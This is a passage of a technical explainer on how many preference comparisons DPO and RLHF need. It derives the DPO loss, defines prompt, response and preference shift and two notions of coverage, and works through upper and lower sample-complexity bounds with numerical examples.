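# How many preference comparisons it takes to learn a policy, and how distribution shift changes the number

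## Learning from comparisons and three kinds of distribution shift

Preference learning trains a model on judgements about its outputs rather than on correct answers. A labeller, usually a person but sometimes another model, compares two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison. A training method uses n comparisons to fit a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy. Developers normally start with a model already trained on text and example answers, called the reference policy, and the training method keeps the new policy close to it.

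Labels take money and time to collect, so it matters how many are needed to reach a given accuracy. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that suffices, or is necessary, to keep an error below a stated size with a stated probability. It depends on how the labels arise, which responses the labellers saw, and whether the policy will meet the same conditions in use as in training. Researchers call a mismatch between those conditions distribution shift, a term that covers at least three different things.

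### The Bradley–Terry model

People disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The theory therefore treats a label as a random draw. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Nobody observes the reward directly. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties it to the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

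If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The better response is preferred 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. So at a gap of 1, about 27 labels in 100 favour the worse response, even though no labeller has made a mistake.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the label probabilities, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The logistic curve flattens at its ends. A reward gap of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of preference and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%, so telling those gaps apart takes far more labels than telling 0 from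 2. This flattening is the source of the curvature constant γ, which measures how sharply the training loss bends around its minimum.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

A policy that simply chased reward would put all its probability on one response per prompt, and would do so even where the estimated reward was wrong. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

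$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how heavily to penalize this divergence.

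This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive as follows. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns the bracket, for each prompt, into

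$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. If the reference policy makes two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the optimum gives the better one a probability of 52.5% at β = 10, 73% at β = 1, and 99.995% at β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues.

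The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons first and then searches for the policy that maximises $J_\beta$ under it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Its loss follows from the closed form in three lines:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

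$$L_n(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)$$

The first line is the closed form solved for the reward. The second puts that reward into the Bradley–Terry model, where $\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses share a prompt. The third replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and takes the negative log-likelihood of the labels, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other. Each step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$, and the step is larger for pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly.

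The first line relies on the assumption that the model can represent $\pi^*$. Theorists often make this assumption, which they call realizability. It can fail because the closed form is the best of all policies, and a real model with a limited number of parameters can represent only some of them.

### Log-linear policies and two measures of error

Most of the theorems concern a simple class of policies. Let $\psi(x,y)$ be a known list of d numbers, the features, that describes a response to a prompt. A log-linear policy has the form

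$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad \|\psi(x,y)\|\le 1, \quad \|\theta\|\le B,$$

where $Z_\theta(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses to the prompt.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses these bounds, and other work differs only in detail. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the exponential by the reference policy, so that θ describes the departure from that policy.

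For a language model, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, read the features as what remains of the network after one removes its last layer, and θ as the weights of that layer. This is a real restriction. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, concede that the builders of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human rankings, could adjust the features as well during reward training. The gain is that the mathematics becomes familiar. If the reference policy is itself log-linear, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss is

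$$\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\big(\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)\big),$$

so DPO amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. The two factors have norms of at most 2B and 2, and the whole expression therefore lies between −4βB and 4βB. That range limits how far out on the flat part of the logistic curve a comparison can fall.

There are two common ways to score the learned policy. Parameter error is the distance $\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|$ between the parameters learned from n comparisons and those the same method would find with unlimited data. The value gap is $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_n)$, the expected reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure $J$ by reward alone, while Song and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from both terms. A user of the policy cares about the value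 gap, but parameter error is often easier to bound.

A small parameter error can go with a large value gap for two separate reasons. The first is that the policy DPO converges to with unlimited data may itself be bad. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three responses of reward 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a policy class with one parameter that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO must raise θ to match those labels, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. With β = 2, and in the limit where only that one pair appears, θ converges to 0.5. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 19% and expected reward falls from 2 to 1.88, while θ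 = −0.5 would have raised expected reward to 2.20. More data doesn't help, because the parameter error is already zero. The policy class can't express the reward, and in that case the mix of compared pairs determines which policy DPO converges to. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that the policy that minimises the DPO loss depends on the data distribution and can differ from the RLHF optimum.

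The other reason lies in how one measures the distance. Zhu and colleagues weight parameter error by the feature differences in the data, so an error in a direction that the comparisons rarely probe hardly counts. A policy that picks whichever response has the highest estimated reward can land on exactly such a response, one that looks good because almost no labels exist to correct it. For every n above 1 they exhibit problems in which this policy has an expected value gap of at least 0.1, even though the weighted parameter error shrinks as n grows. (Pessimism, which discounts poorly supported responses, repairs this.)

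A large parameter error can also have little effect on reward. Suppose one feature separates two responses with a reward gap of 1, and the learned θ is 12 where the ideal is 10. The parameter error is 2, but both policies choose the better response more than 99.99% of the time, and their rewards differ by less than 0.0001.

### What a rate means in labels

Theorems usually bound the error by a constant times a power of $n$, the number of comparisons, rather than stating how many comparisons are needed. That power of $n$ is the rate. If the error falls as $C\,n^{-1/2}$, halving it takes 4 times the comparisons. If it falls as $C\,n^{-1/4}$, halving it takes 16 times. For example, if a method reaches an error of 0.2 with 10,000 comparisons, reaching 0.1 takes 40,000 at the faster rate and 160,000 at the slower one. Reaching 0.02 takes one million at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower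 one.

Some papers bound the squared error, which doubles the exponent, so a squared error that falls as $n^{-1/2}$ is an error that falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. The constant C typically depends on the number of features, the curvature, some measure of coverage and the permitted probability of failure, and it may matter more than the exponent for a realistic number of labels. An upper bound gives a number of comparisons that is enough, though fewer may also be enough. Only a lower bound shows that a particular method, or every method, needs at least a given number.

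In these results, n is the number of independent draws, and the comparisons in a dataset may not be independent. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 25,000 prompts and formed all six pairs from each set of four. This gave 150,000 comparisons, but each response appears in three of them. A theorem that assumes independent comparisons therefore can't be applied with n = 150,000 without further argument.

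### Prompt, response and preference shift

A comparison comes about in three steps, and its probability splits accordingly. Xu and colleagues write the training distribution in this form, here with $\ell$ for the label:

$$P(x,y_1,y_2,\ell) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{prompts}}\;\underbrace{\pi_s(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_s(y_2\mid x)}_{\text{responses}}\;\underbrace{P(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2)}_{\text{labels}}$$

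The sampling policy $\pi_s$ is the policy that generated the responses the labellers saw. It is often the reference policy, but a developer who reuses a public dataset may have responses from another model.

Each factor can differ between training and use. Suppose a company trains an assistant on answers to billing questions, with labellers from one country. Prompt shift is a change in the first factor, as when customers start to ask about data protection. Response shift is a change in the second factor. For example, training may push the assistant towards long, apologetic answers that the sampling policy almost never produced, so no labeller ever compared two of them. Preference shift is a change in the third factor, as when the company sells the assistant abroad and customers there prefer the shorter of two answers, while the labellers preferred the longer one.

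Customers cause the first two changes. The learner causes response shift, and would do so even if customers and labellers were the same people asking the same questions. Xu and colleagues call the first two "exogenous" and response shift "endogenous". Under the closed form, if rewards span a range R, $\pi^*$ can make a response at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. For R = 1, that limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A developer can therefore limit response shift by raising β, although the policy then improves less on the reference. Changing β does not affect what customers ask or like.

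Preference shift changes the correct θ, whereas prompt shift leaves it unchanged if a single θ describes the reward for all prompts. The only concern with prompt shift is then that the old comparisons may contain little information about the features that now matter. If the policy class cannot express the reward, however, prompt shift can also change the best policy in the class, because the best compromise depends on which prompts carry the most weight.

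Papers use "distribution shift" for all three kinds, often without a qualifier. Huang and colleagues mean the drift of the learned policy away from the responses in the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the term the same way, for the mismatch between training on the reference policy's responses and generating responses from the learned policy. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) applies it to the difference between the sampling policy and the ideal one, which exists before training starts. Xu and colleagues mostly mean preference shift, which they address with robust training, minimising the loss under the worst data distribution within some distance ρ of the training distribution.

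Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, come closest to a full breakdown. They separate shifts in prompts, in preferences and in the proportions of different user groups. Because groups may differ in both what they ask and what they like, a change in their proportions shifts prompts and preferences together and is not a fourth factor. Jian and Yang also treat noisy labels as preference shift. If one label in ten flips at random, a 73% preference appears in the data as 68%. They hold the response factor fixed because an offline dataset fixes the response pairs, but the learned policy can still produce different responses.

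### Two definitions of coverage

Coverage is the term for how well the compared responses represent the responses that matter. It has two mathematical forms, which are not interchangeable.

The coverage number λ belongs to log-linear policies. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2))(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2))^\top\big],$$

or, in words, the average squared feature difference along the direction in which the compared responses differ least. Take one prompt, two responses A and B, and one feature with value 1 for A and 0 for B. A pair contributes 1 if it contains both responses and 0 if it contains the same one twice. If the sampling policy produces A half the time, λ = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it produces A 1% of the time, λ = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, and of 10,000 pairs only some 200 set A against B. With a second feature that is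 identical for A and B, λ drops to 0, since no comparison can carry information about its weight.

A bound that contains 1/λ gets worse as the number of features d grows, even if d does not appear in the bound. When the two responses to a prompt are independent draws and no feature vector is longer than 1, the d eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 2. The smallest eigenvalue, λ, is therefore at most 2/d, so 1/λ is at least d/2.

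The second form is the density ratio, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_s(y\mid x)$, between a target policy π and the sampling policy. Its largest value over prompts and responses is the usual coverage coefficient, and smaller is better. Suppose again that the sampling policy produces A 1% of the time, and that the target policy should produce it 90% of the time. The ratio is 90 for A and about 0.1 for B, so the coefficient is 90. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over the target's own responses instead of taking the maximum, which gives about 81 here. If the sampling policy never produced A, both the maximum and the average would be infinite.

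The density ratio depends on the target policy, but λ does not. If the target produces A 1% of the time, as the sampling policy does, the ratio is 1, the best possible, but λ is still 0.02. Now suppose that A and B are equally common in the data, and that a third response, C, has the same feature value as A but never comes up under the sampling policy. A target that favours C has an infinite density ratio, but λ is still 0.5, and what we learn about A from the labels also applies to C, provided the features capture everything that people care about. Kim and colleagues use a coefficient that compares the spread of features under the target and sampling policies. It never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller.

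Coverage conditions differ in which target policies the data must cover. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes coverage of a single policy, ideally the optimal one, from coverage of all policies at once. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) defines the same two coverage coefficients for policies with a KL penalty. Song and colleagues add an intermediate condition that requires coverage only of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. If A makes up 1% of the data, a target policy that produces A 2% of the time has a coefficient of 2. The coefficient for all policies is 100, because one of them always produces A.

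For language, the difference is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the least likely of them has a probability of at most one in $10^{469}$ under any sampling policy. If the policy class contains every possible policy, the coefficient for the whole class is at least $10^{469}$.

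## Bounds when test data match training data

When new prompts, responses and labels follow the same distribution as the n training comparisons, learning from comparisons is ordinary logistic regression, and the squared error of the learned weights falls as d/n. The proof comes before the results on distribution shift because they reuse parts of it.

### The maximum-likelihood argument

Zhu and colleagues prove the result for the weights of a reward model. Let the true reward be $w^{*\top}\psi(x,y)$, and let $u_i=\psi(x_i,y_1)-\psi(x_i,y_2)$ be the feature difference for comparison $i$. Let $\ell_i$ equal 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that $\ell_i=1$ is $p_i=\sigma(w^{*\top}u_i)$. The estimate $\hat w$ minimises the average negative log-likelihood $L_n(w)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss, with $w^\top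 u_i$ inside the logistic function.

The proof measures the error $v=\hat w-w^*$ with the sample version of the coverage matrix, $\Sigma_n=\frac1n\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$:

$$\|v\|_{\Sigma_n}^2=v^\top\Sigma_n v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v^\top u_i)^2.$$

This is the mean squared error in the predicted reward gap over the compared pairs. Without shift, new pairs come from the same distribution, so for large n it is also roughly the error to expect on them.

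Start with the gradient of the loss at the true weights,

$$\nabla L_n(w^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-p_i)\,u_i .$$

Each bracket has mean zero because $p_i$ is the true label probability. With unlimited data the gradient would vanish; with n labels it is pure noise. If $\Sigma_n$ has an inverse, the average size of that noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_n(w^*)\|^2_{\Sigma_n^{-1}}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}u_i\;\le\;\frac{d}{4n},$$

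since $p_i(1-p_i)$ never exceeds 1/4 and the terms $u_i^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}u_i$ always add up to nd. This is where d enters. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms then turns the average into a guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared norm is at most $4(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$.

Next comes curvature. The second derivative of the loss at any w is $\frac1n\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)u_iu_i^\top$, where $q_i$ is the label probability under w. If no admissible w gives a reward gap outside ±M, then $q_i(1-q_i)$ is at least

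$$s=\sigma(M)\,\sigma(-M)=\frac{e^{M}}{(1+e^{M})^2},$$

and the loss rises above its tangent at $w^*$ by at least $\frac s2\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_n}$.

To combine the two, note that $\hat w$ minimises the loss, so $L_n(\hat w)\le L_n(w^*)$. The downward slope at $w^*$ must therefore pay for the whole rise due to curvature:

$$\frac s2\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_n}\le-\nabla L_n(w^*)^\top v\le\|\nabla L_n(w^*)\|_{\Sigma_n^{-1}}\,\|v\|_{\Sigma_n}.$$

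Dividing by $\|v\|_{\Sigma_n}$ and inserting the gradient bound gives

$$\|\hat w-w^*\|_{\Sigma_n}\le\frac4s\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ and the squared error as d/n. Zhu and colleagues state the same bound with an unspecified constant in place of 4. For pairs they give M = LB, where L bounds the length of a feature vector, but for rankings split into pairs they give 2LB. 2LB is the safe value, because two vectors of length L can lie 2L apart.

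Their theorem on rankings also affects how to count n. If a labeller ranks K responses and the developer splits the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, the bound has the same form, but n is the number of rankings. Extra pairs from one ranking can improve $\Sigma_n$ without adding to n. By that count, the film-review data described earlier have n = 25,000, one for each prompt, not 150,000.

### Constants for DPO

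DPO puts $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ where the reward model has w. Each derivative with respect to θ then brings out a factor β, so the gradient bound gains one factor and the curvature gains two. The reward gap can reach M = 4βB, which gives the curvature constant

$$\gamma=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}.$$

Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues follows by the same argument:

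$$\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_n+\kappa I}\le2\sqrt{\frac{4\beta^2}{\gamma^2n}\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)+2\kappa B^2}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The extra constant κ makes the matrix invertible when the data leave some direction unprobed. Xu and colleagues write it as λ, the letter they also use for coverage, but their proof holds for every κ > 0 and so leaves it free. The distinction matters. With κ set equal to the coverage number, the last term alone would allow $\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|$ to reach 2B, which is the greatest distance between any two admissible parameters, and the bound would be empty for every n. When $\Sigma_n$ has an inverse, κ can go to zero. Otherwise Zhu and colleagues suggest letting it shrink in proportion to 1/n, which preserves the rate.

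With κ at zero, and because $\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_n}\ge\lambda\|v\|^2$, an ordinary parameter error of at most ε is certain enough once

$$n\ge\frac{16\,\beta^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2\,\lambda\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Strictly, λ here is the smallest eigenvalue of the sample matrix, which for large n is close to the true coverage number.

The proof assumes that $\theta^*$ itself generated the labels, in other words that the policy class can express the reward. Otherwise, the gradient noise does not have mean zero for each pair. The same step fails for robust training because its gradient has no such simple form, and Xu and colleagues prove only that the parameter error of their robust methods falls as $n^{-1/4}$.

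### Why near-certain labels cost so much

For large βB, γ shrinks as $\beta^2e^{-4\beta B}$, so the count, which contains 1/γ², grows as $e^{8\beta B}$. This happens because when one response is much better, almost every label favours it, and the labels then show which response is better but little about how much better it is. Suppose labellers judge one pair m times, and the true reward gap gives probability p to the better response. The standard error of the estimated gap is then about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 labels when the two responses are equally good and about 12,000 when the gap is 8. Only about four of those 12,000 labels favour the worse response, and the estimate depends on those four.

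| βB | Largest reward gap, 4βB | Label probability at that gap | γ/β² | Factor on n compared with γ/β² = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.240 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.0177 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.000335 | 556,000 |

The last column is pessimistic because it assumes every pair lies at the far end of the logistic curve, when only a few do in a real dataset. The proof also combines the curvature of a near-certain answer with the noise of a coin flip, and no label has both. In the classical large-sample theory of maximum likelihood, the noise shrinks along with the curvature, so the count grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ². By that theory, the factor in the last row would be about 750 even if every pair had a gap of 8.

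### A worked count

Take β = 0.1, B = 1, d = 10, λ = 0.1, a target error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Then $e^{0.4}$ is 1.49 and γ is 0.01 × 0.240, or about 0.0024. The formula gives

$$n=\frac{16\times0.01\times(10+3.0)}{0.0024^2\times0.1\times0.1^2}\approx3.6\times10^8,$$

or roughly 400 million comparisons for ten features.

Most of this number comes from the choice of what to measure, and very little comes from the exponential. With βB = 0.1, every label probability lies between 40% and 60%, and the exponential factor in the table is only 1.1. By the same argument, getting a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in predicted reward gaps on pairs like those in the data requires 360,000 comparisons. Requiring an error of 0.1 in the reward weights $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, in every direction, multiplies that by 1/λ = 10, and requiring it in θ multiplies it again by 1/β² = 100. An error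 of 0.1 in θ changes a predicted reward gap by at most 0.02 and a label probability by at most half a percentage point, which most users would not notice.

The constants are loose as well. By the large-sample approximation, the same target and confidence require at most about 8 million comparisons. Below about 900,000 comparisons, the proposition is trivially true, because the error it allows exceeds 2, the largest possible distance between two points in a ball of radius 1. The last layer of a language model with eight billion parameters commonly has 4,096 features. For that many features, even with the best possible coverage, the formula gives 23 trillion comparisons, but developers get useful policies from a tiny fraction of that number.

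The proposition is therefore a poor guide to how many labels to buy, but it is useful for comparing situations. Data that cover the weakest direction half as well require twice as many comparisons. Doubling d at fixed λ roughly doubles the count, but λ cannot exceed 2/d, so even with the best possible coverage the count grows as d².

### The matching lower bound

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that no method can improve on maximum likelihood's d/n rate by more than a constant factor. The Shah setting has d items, each with its own unknown score, and n comparisons between fixed pairs of items. For any estimator, some set of scores makes the expected squared error, in the data-weighted norm used above, at least a constant times d/n.

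The argument uses a set of score vectors whose size is exponential in d, spaced so that any two differ by about d/n in squared norm. The learner must identify the true vector from the labels. Each comparison provides information proportional to the squared difference it measures, so n comparisons provide about n × d/n = d units. With suitable constants, this is too little to identify one vector among so many. Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument shows their bound for general features is optimal.

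The lower bound requires independent labels, bounded scores, and a known curve that turns score differences into probabilities. The graph that joins compared items must be connected, since otherwise no amount of data could place one group of items relative to another. The sample must also exceed a threshold that depends on the graph. The pairs are fixed before labelling begins, so the theorem doesn't rule out needing fewer comparisons if pairs are chosen as the labels arrive.

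It also does not show that the exponential dependence on B is necessary. For a fixed B, the upper and lower bounds of Shah and colleagues both scale as d/n, but as B grows, the constant in the upper bound rises and the constant in the lower bound falls. Some dependence on B is unavoidable, because they prove that the worst-case error has no limit if B can be arbitrarily large.

Their lower bound on the squared error in ordinary Euclidean distance is of order d²/n, in line with the limit on λ. Their upper bound contains the inverse of the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix, so it depends on which pairs are compared. (The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to all scores changes nothing.) For ten items, this eigenvalue is 0.22 if all pairs are compared equally often, but 0.011 if each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, which makes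 the bound about 20 times larger.

Assuming a known curve from reward gap to win probability matters more than it seems to. Suppose two responses are never compared with each other, but one beats a common opponent 60% of the time and the other 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between them is about 1. If instead the better response wins 75% of the time however large the gap, an assumption statisticians call noisy sorting, both responses beat the opponent at the same rate and cannot be ranked from any number of these comparisons. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that, under noisy sorting, error can stay above a constant even on connected graphs where the Bradley–Terry model would allow exact recovery in the limit.

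### Fitting a reward model first

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the value gaps of RLHF and DPO, measured by reward alone. Let $d_R$ be the number of reward features and $d_P$ the number of policy features. Leaving out coverage factors and logarithms, they obtain

$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

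each plus a remainder of at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ maximises reward without any penalty. The remainder is the price of training on a penalised objective and scoring on an unpenalised one.

The 1/n rate in the DPO bound is consistent with a parameter error of order $n^{-1/2}$. The penalised value gap is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, as shown in the derivation of the closed form, and near its minimum a KL divergence grows with the square of the parameter error. That squared error is of order $d/(\beta^2n)$, so the value gap is of order $d/(\beta n)$.

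When the dimensions are equal, the two expressions cross at n = d/β², which is 1,000 comparisons for d = 10 and β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues infer that RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO with many. This is doubtful when both methods use the same features, because the reward loss and the DPO loss are then the same function, with w written as $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Under the same constraints, the same labels therefore lead to the same policy, and the apparent crossing reflects how each bound was derived. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2026), Shi, Song and colleagues likewise state that the two approaches have equal sample complexity in the plain linear setting.

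The developer also chooses β. A small β shrinks the remainder but increases $d_P/(\beta n)$. The best tradeoff is β of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives DPO a rate of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the same as RLHF. However, the bound treats B as a constant, while expressing a reward gap of R requires 4βB ≥ R, so B has to grow as β shrinks. RLHF can use a β close to zero without a similar increase in its bound, but its policy then picks the response with the highest estimated reward and depends entirely on good coverage.

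The remaining difference is between $d_R$ and $d_P$. Fitting the reward first takes fewer comparisons if the reward needs fewer features than the policy that maximises it.

### A sparse reward that DPO cannot exploit

Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the two methods differ even though both have d features per token and both can express the truth. A response consists of two tokens, a and then b, and its reward is

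$$r(a,b)=\beta\,w_1^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b).$$

Only k of the d entries of $w_1$ are non-zero, and $e_1$ picks out a single feature. A reward model reads the finished response, so its weights for the first token are just $w_1$, which is sparse. A language model has to choose a before it has written b. Its probability for a must take into account how good the continuations are likely to be, and the closed form makes this precise. The best policy chooses a with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}$, where

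$$q(a)=\beta\,w_1^\top\psi(a)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[e^{\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b)}\big].$$

The second term combines the reward with the reference policy. In this construction it involves all the features, so the DPO weights for the first token are dense even though the reward is sparse.

Both methods are given the correct weights for the second token, so they only have to learn those for the first. Shi and colleagues measure the mean squared error in reward gaps over the compared pairs. For DPO, this error is at least of order d/n once n is of order d², up to logarithms. A reward model restricted to k non-zero weights achieves an error of order (k log d)/n. The difference is large when k is much smaller than d. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

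How much of this would carry over to a real reward depends on k. Shi and colleagues cite Yao, He and Gastpar, who found that a reward model on frozen features worked well with between 4.2% and 7.5% of its weights non-zero. At d = 4,096, d/(k log d) would then be between 1.6 and 2.9, a saving that unknown constants could cancel.

Finding the best k weights generally requires searching through subsets of features. The computationally practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its error bound is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This is larger than d/n where the lower bound for DPO applies, with n at least of order d², so the theorem proves no advantage for the practical estimator. The difference in value gap is also proven only over a narrow range of n, because the upper bound for RLHF lies below the lower bound for DPO only while n is less than about d³/(k log d). For d =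 1,000 and k = 50, that range is roughly one to three million comparisons. The theorems cover responses of two tokens. Shi and colleagues expect the mechanism to operate in longer responses, which is plausible because each token's probability there must also reflect everything that may follow it.

### When a model class cannot express the truth

All the rates above assume realizability. When it fails, which method is left with more error depends on which class falls short.

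If the reward model is adequate but the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. In the limit, RLHF learns the reward exactly and then finds the best available policy, while DPO finds the policy that best fits the labels. That policy can be worse, as in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues. If the policy class is adequate but the reward model is too small, the order reverses, because DPO doesn't use the faulty reward model. Nika and colleagues quantify this for linear rewards. If the best linear reward is off by up to $\epsilon$, their bound for RLHF contains a $2\epsilon$ term that never goes away. The corresponding term for DPO can shrink with β if the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the ideal one stays bounded as β falls.

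Shi and colleagues prove that when both classes fall short, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the two classes express exactly the same rewards. If one class is strictly richer, either method can win, and they give examples of both outcomes whichever class is richer. In practice, there are reasons to expect either class to fall short. The reward model might because it can be much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, which used a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. The policy might because, at equal size, it has the harder task. It has to encode the value of every partial response, while the reward model only has to score finished ones.

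Shi and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. In one test, they froze the first half of the policy's layers, which left it too weak to express the ideal policy. RLHF with the exact reward then beat online DPO, a variant of DPO that samples new pairs during training. In the other, they left the policy unrestricted but trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, and online DPO beat RLHF.

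The experiment on sample size compared a reward model with a DPO policy, each trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of preferences about safety and quality. When comparisons were scarce, the reward model's rewards were more accurate than those implied by the DPO policy, for both safety and quality preferences. That agrees with the theory, but the two models also differ in their output layers, so the experiment doesn't show that sparsity is the cause.

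## Offline bounds when the learned policy leaves the data

Without distribution shift, only the error on pairs like those the labellers saw matters. But a trained policy produces new responses, and with a fixed dataset nobody labels them. Accurate estimates of the reward gaps between compared responses may then guarantee little about the policy's value. How many comparisons are enough depends on which policies the data must cover, and this differs greatly between training methods.

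### Four responses and one unlucky label

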